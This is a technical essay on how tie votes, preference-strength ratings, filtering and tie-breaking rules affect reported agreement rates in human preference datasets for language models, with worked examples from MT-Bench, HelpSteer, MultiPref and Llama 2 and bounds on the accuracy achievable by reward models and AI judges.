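The tie option helps distinguish indifferent pairs from divided ones. If everyone is indifferent, 40% of raters might vote for a tie and 30% for each response. If tastes are firmly divided, half will pick each response and nobody will vote for a tie. Without the tie option, only repeated votes by the same people could tell these pairs apart. The tie share is more useful here than exact agreement, which is lower on the indifferent pair (34%) than on the divided one (50%), even though the indifferent raters all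 feel the same way.

### Four ways to score tie votes

A published agreement rate also depends on how the researchers scored tie votes. Take a dataset in which half the pairs are clear, with 95% of raters preferring the same response and nobody voting for a tie. The other half are evenly split. The table shows the agreement rate for the whole dataset under four scoring rules and three possible tie shares on the evenly split pairs:

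| Scoring rule | No tie votes | 40% tie votes | 80% tie votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, with a coin flip in place of each tie vote | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 62% | 78% |
| Half credit when one rater votes for a tie and the other picks a response | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| Drop every comparison between raters that includes a tie vote | 70% | 80% | 89% |

Two raters agree on the clear pairs 90.5% of the time under every rule. If 40% of votes on the evenly split pairs are ties, two raters cast the same vote on those pairs 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 34% of the time, which lowers the average across both kinds of pairs to 62%. Another 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, one rater votes for a tie and the other picks a response. Giving these cases half credit raises agreement on the evenly split pairs to 58% and the average to 74%.

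The half-credit rule gives a higher rate than the forced choice only because it gives full credit when both raters vote for a tie. Two raters flipping coins would match in half of those cases. A team can therefore estimate the forced-choice rate from three-answer votes by giving half credit whenever at least one of the two raters votes for a tie:

a² + b² + ½(1 − (1−t)²).

This estimate assumes that people who vote for a tie would otherwise guess. If they lean slightly towards the response that most others prefer, the estimate is too low.

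### What dropping tie votes removes

Dropping tie votes raises the rate because it removes near-tied pairs more often than clear ones. Two raters both name a winner with probability (1−t)². That is 36% on the evenly split pairs with 40% tie votes, and 100% on the clear pairs. The evenly split pairs make up half the dataset but only 0.36/1.36 = 26% of the remaining comparisons between raters, so the agreement rate is

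(0.905 + 0.36 × 0.5)/1.36 ≈ 80%.

Half of the pairs are near-tied, although at most 42% could be if this agreement rate came from forced choices. The bound still holds for the comparisons that remain after ties are excluded, but these no longer represent the dataset.

With many votes per pair, a team can avoid this problem by calculating agreement for each pair and weighting all pairs equally. In this example, that gives 70%. The method doesn't work with two votes per pair, because a single tie vote removes the whole pair.

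Equal weights don't correct for differences between the people who name a winner and those who don't. Suppose 10% of raters prefer the first response and everyone else sees no difference. In a forced choice, the first response would get 55% of the votes if the indifferent raters split evenly, so the pair is near-tied. With a tie option, only the 10% name a winner, so dropping the tie votes makes the pair look unanimous.

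### Human agreement on MT-Bench

The 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports agreement both with and without tie votes. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has two turns, a request and a follow-up, such as writing a travel blog post and then rewriting it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

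Six models answered the questions. They ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers and could declare a tie. Each judged at least 20 questions, for a total of about 3,000 votes. The last three rows of the table are calculations from the published figures:

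| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between two raters | 721 | 707 |
| Exact agreement | 63% | 67% |
| Comparisons without a tie vote | 479 | 474 |
| Agreement without tie votes | 81% | 82% |
| Share of votes that are ties | 21% | 22% |
| Chance that a second rater confirms a tie | 43% | 53% |
| Estimated forced-choice agreement | 71% | 71% |

The paper calls the published counts votes, but these calculations treat them as comparisons between two raters, which fits its other counts better. For example, the first-turn count for agreement between two ways of using GPT-4 as a judge is 1,138. The 80 questions and 15 pairings of the six models gave 1,200 pairs of answers, and each method gave one verdict per pair. Counting both methods' verdicts would give up to 2,400, so the 1,138 are most likely comparisons.

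When one rater voted for a tie in the first turn, the other rater also did so about 43% of the time. The two raters agreed in 63% of the 721 comparisons, or about 454. Both picked a winner in 479 comparisons, and they picked the same one in 81% of those, or about 388. The other 66 agreements must have been ties. In another 176 comparisons, only one rater voted for a tie. That makes 308 tie votes out of 1,442, and the other rater matched 132 of them. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 46%.

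If tie votes were spread evenly over the pairs, a second rater would confirm a tie only 21% of the time. The actual rate is higher, so some pairs must attract many more tie votes than others. For example, a tie share of 43% on half the pairs and zero on the rest would produce this rate. That is very similar to the example above, where a tie share of 40% on half the pairs gave 62% exact agreement, or 80% after dropping ties. The 43% share is also close to one third, the tie share at which exact agreement is lowest when the remaining votes split evenly.

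The forced-choice estimate gives half credit for the 242 comparisons that include a tie vote, so it is (388 + 121)/721 ≈ 71%. This is about ten points below the 81% that the paper quotes as agreement between humans. It is close to the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found for research reports and the 72% to 73% in the summarisation and instruction-following datasets, so the 81% is not evidence that MT-Bench's experts were more consistent than other raters.

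Using 81% as a forced-choice rate would also make the limit on the near-tied share too low, at 40% instead of 61%. Cohen's kappa doesn't solve the problem, because it rises from about 0.43 with ties as a third category to about 0.62 without them, assuming the order of the answers doesn't affect the votes.

People confirmed ties more often in the second turn than in the first, but the gap is only about twice its standard error and may be due to chance. The votes may also not be fully independent. Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgement and were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. If the dataset contains these changed votes, human agreement is somewhat inflated.

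### Two models of tie votes

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it in 1967 by assuming that raters name a winner only if the difference they perceive is large enough. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, use this model to train language models on tied pairs as well as clear ones. If d is the difference between the two responses' scores and α is the threshold, then

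chance of picking the first response = 1/(1 + e^(α−d)),

chance of picking the second response = 1/(1 + e^(α+d)),

and the remaining probability is the tie share. With φ = e^α, equally good responses have a tie share of

(φ − 1)/(φ + 1).

When α is zero, φ is 1, nobody votes for a tie, and the formula for the first response reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, use it to turn experts' comparisons of Chinese paintings into scores. In this model, the chances of the first response, the second response and a tie are in the proportions

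e^r₁ : e^r₂ : ν × e^((r₁+r₂)/2),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and ν measures how readily raters vote for a tie. For equal scores the proportions are 1 : 1 : ν, so the tie share is

ν/(2 + ν).

Either model can be set to give any tie share below 100% for equally good responses. A share of 40% requires φ = 7/3 or ν = 4/3. With these values, the models differ mainly on clear pairs. The table assumes that the same raters would follow the Bradley–Terry model in a forced choice:

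| Split in a forced choice | Tie share, Rao–Kupper | Tie share, Davidson | Exact agreement, Rao–Kupper | Exact agreement, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 40% | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| 70–30 | 34% | 38% | 39% | 37% |
| 90–10 | 16% | 29% | 66% | 50% |
| 95–5 | 9% | 23% | 80% | 59% |

In the Davidson model, many raters vote for a tie even on pairs that would have a clear winner in a forced choice. A tie vote is therefore weaker evidence that a pair is near-tied than in the Rao–Kupper model.

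The models also predict different effects from dropping tie votes. In the Davidson model, a pair that splits 90–10 in a forced choice keeps that split among the remaining votes, because removing the tie term leaves the Bradley–Terry proportions. In the Rao–Kupper model, the same pair splits about 95–5, and agreement rises from 82% to 90%. Under that model, dropping ties would inflate agreement on individual pairs, in addition to removing near-tied pairs from the dataset.

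Both models give every pair with equal scores the same tie share. They can't represent a dataset in which some evenly split pairs get many tie votes because raters are indifferent, while others get none because raters are divided. Raters also differ in how readily they vote for a tie, which a single value of α or ν doesn't capture.

### How often people vote for a tie

People vote for ties more often when two models are closely matched. Among the Chatbot Arena matchups that Lee studied, the median tie rate was 11.4%, and one matchup in ten had a rate above 22.9%. Among matchups with a win rate within ten points of 50%, the median was 21.1%, although only about six matchups were this close. The correlation between the tie rate and the size of the margin was −0.575.

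This fits both models of ties, but it doesn't show how many pairs are near-tied. Even in the close matchups, people named a winner about four times out of five. Some of those choices were probably obvious, and others may have been little better than guesses.

Guo and colleagues report a much higher tie rate of 29.4% for a published set of Chatbot Arena conversations. Users of the website can vote that two responses are tied or that both are bad. One possible explanation for the gap is that Lee counted only plain ties, while Guo and colleagues counted both kinds of vote. The two studies also cover different votes, and a median across matchups can differ from the rate for all votes together.

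Counting "tie" and "both bad" as separate votes lowers exact agreement further. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and the rest split evenly between the two responses. If half of that 40% vote "tie" and half vote "both bad", exact agreement is 26% instead of 34%, even though everyone in the 40% thinks that neither response is better.

In the study by Fan and colleagues, 30% of the human comparisons were ties. If evenly split pairs had tie shares between 11% and 30%, exact agreement on them would be between 34% and 41%. Evenly split pairs probably have higher tie shares than the average for a whole dataset, but those shares would have to exceed two thirds for the tie option to increase exact agreement.

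Ties can also come from quality scores. Guo and colleagues found identical scores for 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. In a version that labels one response in each pair as preferred, 12.1% of pairs still have identical scores. In one such pair, both answers describe Ninette de Valois as a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but one is labeled as better, so a model trained on this label learns a preference that the scores don't support.

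### Ties and win rates

Dropping ties distorts agreement rates, but it does little harm when the aim is to learn which of two models people prefer. Lee recalculated the matchups' margins with each tie counted as half a vote for both models, and the 10th-percentile margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105. A tie rate of 21% should produce this drop, since half votes multiply the margin by one minus the tie rate. Counting every tie as a vote against one of the models reduced the margin to 0.093. Elsewhere in the study, Lee gives the 10th-percentile margin without ties as 0.082 rather than 0.133, so the relative changes are more informative than the values.

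A team that expects 21% ties and counts them as half votes needs about 235 votes to detect the smaller margin, about a quarter more than the 186 it would need without ties. Lee's estimate of 300 is too high because it rises with the inverse square of the margin, as if every vote still named a winner. Half votes shrink the margin, but they also make the results less variable, because a tie always counts as exactly one half. Of the 235 votes, the same 186 would name a winner, so the team can drop the ties without weakening the test.

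### Differences between raters

Zhao and colleagues found that individual experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, though the experts were comparing paintings and not AI responses. The 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, compared pairs on five criteria, including brush technique and composition. All five experts in a genre judged the same 612 pairs, which gave 45,900 judgements in total.

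If the experts with the highest and lowest tie rates had judged the same pairs, they would have disagreed on at least 25.7% of them, even if they chose the same winner whenever both chose one. Telling experts when to vote for a tie could reduce this kind of disagreement without changing anyone's view of the paintings.

Experts with higher tie rates agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. If they measured agreement on individual answers, the pattern could also arise because the consensus is rarely a tie, so most tie votes count as mismatches. Their explanation is more convincing if they compared overall rankings of the paintings, as they did for most of their other measures. The evidence comes from only 15 people.

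All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs, and at least four did so on 65.6%. These figures imply that any two experts gave the same answer on 63% to 70% of pairs, on average. When the experts judged 30 of their pairs again during the same phase of the study, they repeated between 78.3% and 93.3% of their answers. Each expert's own inconsistency therefore can't explain all the disagreement between experts, although some may have remembered their first answers.

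Papers often report agreement rates without enough information to separate the effect of ties. Jin and colleagues, for example, report their annotators' agreement rates but don't say how they scored tie votes. The rates are 76.67%, 78.67% and 80.00%, which correspond to exactly 230, 236 and 240 matches on the study's 300 pairs, so the researchers seem to have kept all the pairs, including those with tie votes.

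If these are rates of exact agreement, their average is 78.4%. The forced-choice rate could be as high as 89% if every mismatch was between a tie and a winner, or much lower if many of the matches were ties. The number of comparisons with zero, one and two tie votes would be enough to estimate the forced-choice rate.

### Majority labels and tie-breaking rules

Developers often combine several votes into one label per pair, so they need a rule for when raters disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how much this rule can matter, using MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, which Jha reduces to a win for response A, a win for response B or a tie.

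The two experts gave the same answer on 49.9% of pairs. In a forced choice, such a low rate would mean that practically every pair was tied. With a tie option, it could also arise if, on every pair, 66% of experts preferred one response, 12% preferred the other and 22% voted for a tie. Splitting those ties evenly between the two responses gives p = 0.77, well outside the near-tied range.

Since two people can't form a majority when they disagree, the rule decides about half of the expert labels. Jha compared the experts' labels with the crowdworkers' labels under several rules. Three of them rank the possible labels and give a split pair whichever of its two votes ranks higher:

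| Rule for split votes | Experts and crowd have different labels | Experts and crowd name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| A before B before tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| B before tie before A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| A before tie before B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Every split counts as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| No rule: only pairs where each group is unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |

Suppose one expert votes A and the other votes B, while one crowdworker votes B and the other votes tie. Under the first rule, the experts' label is A and the crowdworkers' label is B, so the groups appear to contradict each other. Under the second rule, both labels are B. Under the third, the experts' label is A and the crowdworkers' is a tie. Under the fourth, both are ties. The same four votes can count as a contradiction, a partial difference or full agreement, depending on the rule.

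On about 265 pairs, both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other. These are 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each group is unanimous, but only 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs tend to be easier, but it is a minimum only if the groups would contradict each other more often on the remaining pairs, where at least one group is split. When every split counts as a tie, those remaining pairs can't produce opposite winners.

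When the groups differ, often one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Of the unanimous MultiPref pairs, 14.4% have a tie from one group and a winner from the other, and 9.2% have opposite winners. Jha found a similar pattern in 246 MT-Bench comparisons on which the benchmark's authors agreed among themselves and so did its recruited experts. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these comparisons but chose opposite winners on only 8.5%.

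The choice of rule had less effect on the ranking of the six models. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the models identically under four of the five rules. Under the fifth, "A before tie before B", their rankings put four models in different places. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, which favours response B over response A by 1.78 to 1. A ranking averages over thousands of labels, so many of the changes cancel out, but this doesn't help a developer who trains a model on individual labels. Jha recommends keeping each annotator's votes, which lets other researchers apply a different rule.

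## What do ratings of preference strength add?

Like a tie option, strength ratings can help distinguish pairs on which raters are indifferent from pairs on which they are divided. They also allow several more ways of calculating agreement, which can give very different figures for the same votes.

### Scales and agreement statistics

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a five-level scale: "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". A seven-level scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* used this scale without the neutral 0, because the developers wanted them to look closely at small differences and choose a side. The 0 can still appear in the final labels, which are rounded averages of several votes.

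Take a near-tied pair whose five possible answers, from "A much better" to "B much better", have shares of 10%, 35%, 20%, 25% and 10%. If we split the "about the same" votes evenly, p is 0.55. Two raters choose the same answer with probability

0.1² + 0.35² + 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.1² ≈ 25%.

This is exact agreement. If the ratings are reduced to A, B or tie, the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%, and agreement is 37%. Direction agreement, which leaves out the tie votes, is (0.45² + 0.35²)/0.8² ≈ 51%. Agreement within one step is 61%, because it also counts neighbouring answers, such as "about the same" and "B slightly better".

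The 61%, the highest of these figures, is weak evidence that raters agree, because raters who chose among the five answers at random would be within one step of each other 52% of the time. On a scale without a middle answer, −1 and +1 are neighbours, so if half the raters choose each, agreement within one step is 100%, even though two raters prefer the same response only half the time.

### Weighted kappa

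Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. In the most common version, the weight is the square of the number of steps between two answers. On a five-level scale, neighbouring answers have a weight of 1 and opposite ends have a weight of 16. Weighted kappa is then

κ = 1 − (average weight for two answers to the same pair) / (average weight for two unrelated answers).

To see how clear pairs affect it, suppose half of a dataset's pairs are like the near-tied one above. On each pair in the other half, 60% of raters call one response much better, 30% call it slightly better and 10% see no difference. The responses appear in random order.

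| Statistic | Near-tied pairs | Clear pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 25% | 46% | 35% |
| Agreement on A, B or tie | 37% | 82% | 59% |
| Direction agreement | 51% | 100% | 78% |
| Agreement within one step | 61% | 88% | 74% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The average weight for two answers to the same pair is 2.78 on near-tied pairs and 0.90 on clear ones, or 1.84 overall. For two unrelated answers it is 4.10, so kappa is 1 − 1.84/4.10 ≈ 0.55. Kappa would be 0.39 if the weight were the number of steps between the answers instead of its square, and 0.19 if all disagreements counted equally. A paper that reports a kappa therefore has to state which weights it used.

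With squared weights, kappa is also the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between pairs. Adding clear pairs increases this share. If 80% of the pairs in the example were clear, kappa would rise from 0.55 to 0.74, even though no rater would vote differently on any pair.

### Opposite votes with different strengths

Suppose half of the raters call the first response slightly better and the other half call the second slightly better. On another pair, the raters also split evenly, but they all choose "much better". Exact agreement and direction agreement are 50% on both pairs. The strength ratings suggest that raters barely care about the difference on the first pair and have opposing tastes on the second. Weighted kappa with quadratic weights also distinguishes the pairs. Opposite "slightly better" votes are two steps apart and opposite "much better" votes are four,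 so the second disagreement gets four times the weight.

This reading can be wrong because people use scales differently. The painting experts studied by Zhao and colleagues scored single paintings from 1 to 5, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. A "much better" vote from someone who favours extreme answers may mean no more than another person's "slightly better".

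Whole groups of raters can differ too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor supplied the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and another supplied those for non-English prompts. The first vendor's labels cluster around −2 and +2, while the second's cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, and that the non-English prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the responses.

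Even a few raters who exaggerate can produce strong votes in both directions. On the near-tied pair above, 10% of raters choose "A much better" and 10% choose "B much better". A group of four raters would include at least one of each about 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found opposite strong preferences on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref, which also has four votes per pair. Exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain the 11%, because MultiPref must also contain clear pairs, where opposite strong votes would be rarer. But we can't assume that all of the 11% are divided pairs. Strong votes can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a quarter of the "much better" votes changed when raters saw the pair again.

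Raters' strength ratings fit their other judgements. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 before comparing the two. Among pairs with a final label of "much better", 93% had scores three or four points apart. Since the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, this shows that they were consistent, but not that other people would share their strong preferences.

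### Removing outlying votes

The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference also used the scale from −3 to +3 without a 0. Wang and colleagues attribute the dataset's weighted kappa of 0.890 to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering of the votes. Each pair received three to five votes, and they calculated kappa after keeping only the three closest votes and dropping pairs where these still differed by more than two points.

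*HelpSteer2-Preference* used the same procedure and gives kappa at each stage:

| Votes included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, without the pairs where these differed by more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

Removing disagreement therefore accounts for 0.389 of the final 0.878, or about 44%. Wang and colleagues don't give the figure for their unfiltered votes, so we can't tell how much of their 0.890 also comes from removing disagreement. They list the 0.890 next to the older dataset's 0.878, but their analysis includes pairs with an average of 0, so the comparable figure for the older dataset is 0.843.

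Agreement is even lower among unfiltered votes in other datasets. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where they used the difference between the scores each rater gave the two responses.

The filter makes a divided pair look unanimous more often when more raters vote on it. Suppose half the pool of raters would vote −2 and half would vote +2. With three raters, the pair survives only if they all vote the same way, which happens 25% of the time. With four raters it survives 62.5% of the time, and with five it always survives. Whenever it survives, the three remaining votes are identical. The only opposite votes that can survive together are −1 and +1, so the released votes can't be used to identify pairs where raters had strong and opposing preferences.

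This affects research that uses the released votes. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong votes predict another rater's preference. They hid one vote on a HelpSteer3 pair, kept the case if the remaining raters all preferred the same response, and checked whether the hidden vote matched. It matched 96.35% of the time when the remaining votes had an average strength of 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when the average was higher.

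The filter guarantees the 100% agreement. If two raters prefer the same response with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them gave a rating of 2 or 3. A third vote for the other response would be at least three points from that rating, so the developers would have removed the vote or the whole pair. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result doesn't imply universal agreement. It is also no evidence that strong votes predict agreement before filtering.

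Their counts do show how little disagreement the filter leaves. The 96.35% corresponds to 118 mismatches among 3,236 votes. With three votes per pair, each mismatch comes from a different pair, so only 118 of the 2,467 pairs in this test split two to one. Two raters preferred the same response about 97% of the time. In a forced-choice dataset, that rate would mean that at most about 7% of pairs were near-tied, but here the limit applies only to the votes and pairs left after filtering.

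### Accuracy by rated strength in Llama 2

An older set of results shows how much predictions of human votes can depend on strength. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a family of language models from Meta and the reward models used to train it. Raters had to choose one of two responses and say whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred the response that the rater had chosen:

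| Rater's answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness votes | Safety model on safety votes |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All votes | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Touvron and colleagues say that human agreement was also higher when the responses were more distinct, but they give no rates. We would expect the pattern in the table if weak ratings are more common on near-tied pairs. It could also arise if the reward models missed small differences that most people would notice.

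Each row in the table groups individual votes, not pairs, so two raters' votes on the same pair can fall in different rows. A rater who calls a response "significantly better" may be the only one who thinks so. The safety figures also have a selection effect, because the researchers left out cases in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

The overall accuracy is an average of the four rows, which limits how many votes can be in the top row. At most a third of the helpfulness votes and a quarter of the safety votes can be "significantly better". A developer who reported accuracy only on the "significantly better" votes could raise the helpfulness figure from 63.2% to 80.7% by leaving out at least two thirds of the data.

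### Keeping only strongly rated pairs

Filtering by strength raises agreement between raters in the same way. Take the dataset with half near-tied and half clear pairs from the kappa example, and count each "about the same" vote as a coin flip:

| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Near-tied share of those kept | Agreement between the two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% | 70.5% |
| First rater says "much better" | 40% | 25% | 84% |
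| Both raters say "much better" | 20% | 10% | 95% |

The raters are the same in each row. The filter removes near-tied pairs more often than clear ones because strong votes are rarer on near-tied pairs. It also selects votes that are more likely than average to match other raters' votes, even on clear pairs, because in this example a rater who calls a response in a clear pair "much better" always picks the favourite. If the first rater's vote were used only to select pairs, and two other raters then judged them, those two would agree 80.5% of the time instead of 84%.

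A report on filtered data should state the filtering rule, the share of pairs removed and the agreement rate before filtering. It should also say whether it measures agreement on the same votes it used to select the pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives enough information to work out how much it filtered. After quality checks it had 821 judgements, of which 148 were ties and 382 were slight preferences. The reward model's 72.8% accuracy was measured on the other 291, or 35% of the total.

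Filtering out near-tied pairs can still be sensible for training, since a vote on such a pair contains little information about which response people prefer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference strength but trained only on the top two, which they treated as equivalent. Liu and colleagues argue that this wastes votes that took raters time to give, and propose a way to use all of them.

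### Graded answers as estimates of p

Liu, Pan and colleagues treat each answer as an estimate of the preference probability. On a five-level scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. If Z is the number for a randomly drawn rater's answer, they assume that

E[Z] = p

for every pair, so the answers are right on average even if individual raters are far off. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

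If the assumption holds, graded answers are never noisier than forced-choice votes. A number between 0 and 1 with average p has a variance of at most p(1−p), which is the variance of a forced-choice vote. For p = 0.6, the assumption would hold if 60% of raters answered "same" and 40% answered "slightly better". The variance would then be 0.015 instead of 0.24, so one graded answer would be as precise as the average of 16 forced-choice votes.

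But the strength of a preference is different from the share of people who hold it. If two responses are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone might call the clean version slightly better. The average answer would then be 0.75, even though p is close to 1. In the example above, the clear pairs have p = 0.95 and an average answer of 0.875. Treating 0.875 as p would give 78% agreement instead of 90.5%. Using ordinary strength ratings as p would therefore tend to make a dataset look closer to tied than it is.

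The paper's solution is to change the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters then have to predict other people's choices, and they may share the same mistaken idea of what people like. The ox contest didn't have this problem, since an ox's weight doesn't depend on who is guessing. Errors also can't cancel out at the ends of the scale. When p is 1, any answer below 1 lowers the average, and no answer can be above 1 to offset it.

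These instructions would also change what agreement means. If every rater correctly judged that the population was evenly split, they would all answer "same", and exact agreement on a tied pair would be 100%.

The experiments in the paper don't test the assumption on people. An existing reward model supplied a value of p for each pair, and the researchers drew simulated answers whose average was p by design. They trained small reward models on these answers and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferred responses:

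| Simulated answers | Accuracy, Llama-based model | Accuracy, Gemma-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The value of p itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle answer. Researchers could test this with people by asking one group for forced choices and another for graded answers on the same pairs, with enough votes on each pair to compare the averages.

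Other training methods rely less on the exact values of the ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* counted a "better" vote twice and a "much better" vote three times, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger votes, as Touvron and colleagues had done, left it at 91.5%. Both methods assume that the levels are evenly spaced. Khorasani and colleagues say their test of strength labels doesn't establish this. *ResponseRank* (2025) avoids the assumption by using only the order of the ratings. It compares stated strengths only within the same annotator, so it isn't affected if some people say "clearly better" more readily than others.

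## Does the limit also apply to reward models and AI judges?

Near-tied pairs also limit how often reward models and AI judges can agree with people, but this limit is higher than the one on agreement between people. If two raters agree 73% of the time, a model could agree with individual raters up to 84% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects no differences that people miss.

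### The best fixed prediction

A reward model's scores don't change, so it always picks the same response of a pair. An AI judge does the same if its verdict doesn't vary between runs. The best such model picks whichever response most raters prefer, and it matches a randomly drawn rater with probability

max(p, 1−p) = ½ + |p − ½|.

If 80% of raters prefer the first response, a model that picks it matches 80% of their votes. Two raters agree with each other only 68% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority.

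| Share of raters who prefer the more popular response | Best model matches a rater | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model's advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, when three quarters of raters prefer the same response. It disappears on exact ties, where nobody can predict a vote better than chance, and on unanimous pairs.

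A judge whose verdicts vary like a rater's loses this advantage. If it picked the first response 80% of the time and the second 20%, it would match people 68% of the time, as often as another rater would. Averaging several runs removes some of this variation. When Fan and colleagues averaged three scoring runs of their judge, its agreement with human votes rose from 72.4% to 75.1%.

### The range of the accuracy ceiling

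The *accuracy ceiling*, C, is the highest rate at which any fixed prediction per pair can match single raters' votes. It is the average of max(p, 1−p) over the dataset:

C = ½ + E|p − ½|.

The agreement rate depends on the average squared distance of p from one half, and the ceiling on the average distance. One doesn't determine the other, but it does limit it. No distance exceeds ½, so |p − ½| is at least 2(p − ½)² on every pair, and C is at least A. In the other direction, an average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so E|p − ½| is at most √((A − ½)/2). Together these give

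A ≤ C ≤ ½ + √((A − ½)/2).

| Agreement rate A | Lowest possible ceiling | Ceiling under a symmetric Beta distribution | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 63% | 63% | 72% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The ceiling equals the agreement rate A if the dataset contains only unanimous pairs and exact ties, and it is highest for a given A if all pairs are equally far from an even split. A reward model with 73% accuracy on a dataset with 73% agreement might therefore be at the ceiling, or it might be as much as 11 points below it.

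We can also use the upper bound in reverse to check published figures. If a model matches raters at rate m, the ceiling is at least m, so two raters must agree at least m² + (1−m)² of the time. For example, if a model is 80% accurate, two people who vote on the same kind of pairs must agree at least 68% of the time.

### The same bounds in 1967

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, derived these bounds for a different problem. They studied a simple method that labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in a collection. Suppose the items are pairs of responses and each label is one rater's vote. In a very large collection, the most similar pair is almost identical to the new one and has almost the same p. Copying its label then amounts to predicting one rater's vote from another rater's vote on the same pair, so the method fails as often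 as two raters disagree.

In the notation of Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, the error rate approaches 2E[η(1−η)], where η is the probability of one of the two labels. This is 1 − A with η in place of p. If R* is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve, the result is

R* ≤ 2E[η(1−η)] ≤ 2R*(1−R*).

Since R* is 1 − C, the left-hand inequality means that A is at most C. The right-hand one becomes 1 − A ≤ 2C(1−C), which rearranges to the upper bound on C. Cover and Hart also proved that no tighter bounds are possible.

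Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised the result as an error rate of at most twice the minimum. For preference data, this means even the best model is wrong at least half as often as two raters disagree. If raters agree 73% of the time, they disagree 27% of the time, so no model can have an error rate below 13.5%. The full formula raises this lower bound to 16%.

### GPT-4 and the human majority on MT-Bench

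In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time. At that level of human agreement, the highest rate at which any judge could match human votes is between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4 could reach 85% without special insight. The paper interprets the result as GPT-4 siding with the majority, which is probably right.

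Even the four-point lead is uncertain, as it is slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the comparisons as independent. The two figures also cover different pairs, because GPT-4 could declare ties too, and its verdict counted as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed it. Dropping ties probably removed many pairs that GPT-4 would have got wrong. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in each turn of the conversation. People agreed with each other less often than that in the first turn, but not in the second.

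The paper notes that a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. For example, when three people vote A, A and B, a judge who votes A matches two of them. The paper therefore also compares people with the majority vote on each pair, and calls the result the upper bound for GPT-4's agreement with humans. Without ties, this bound is 90% in the first turn and 91% in the second.

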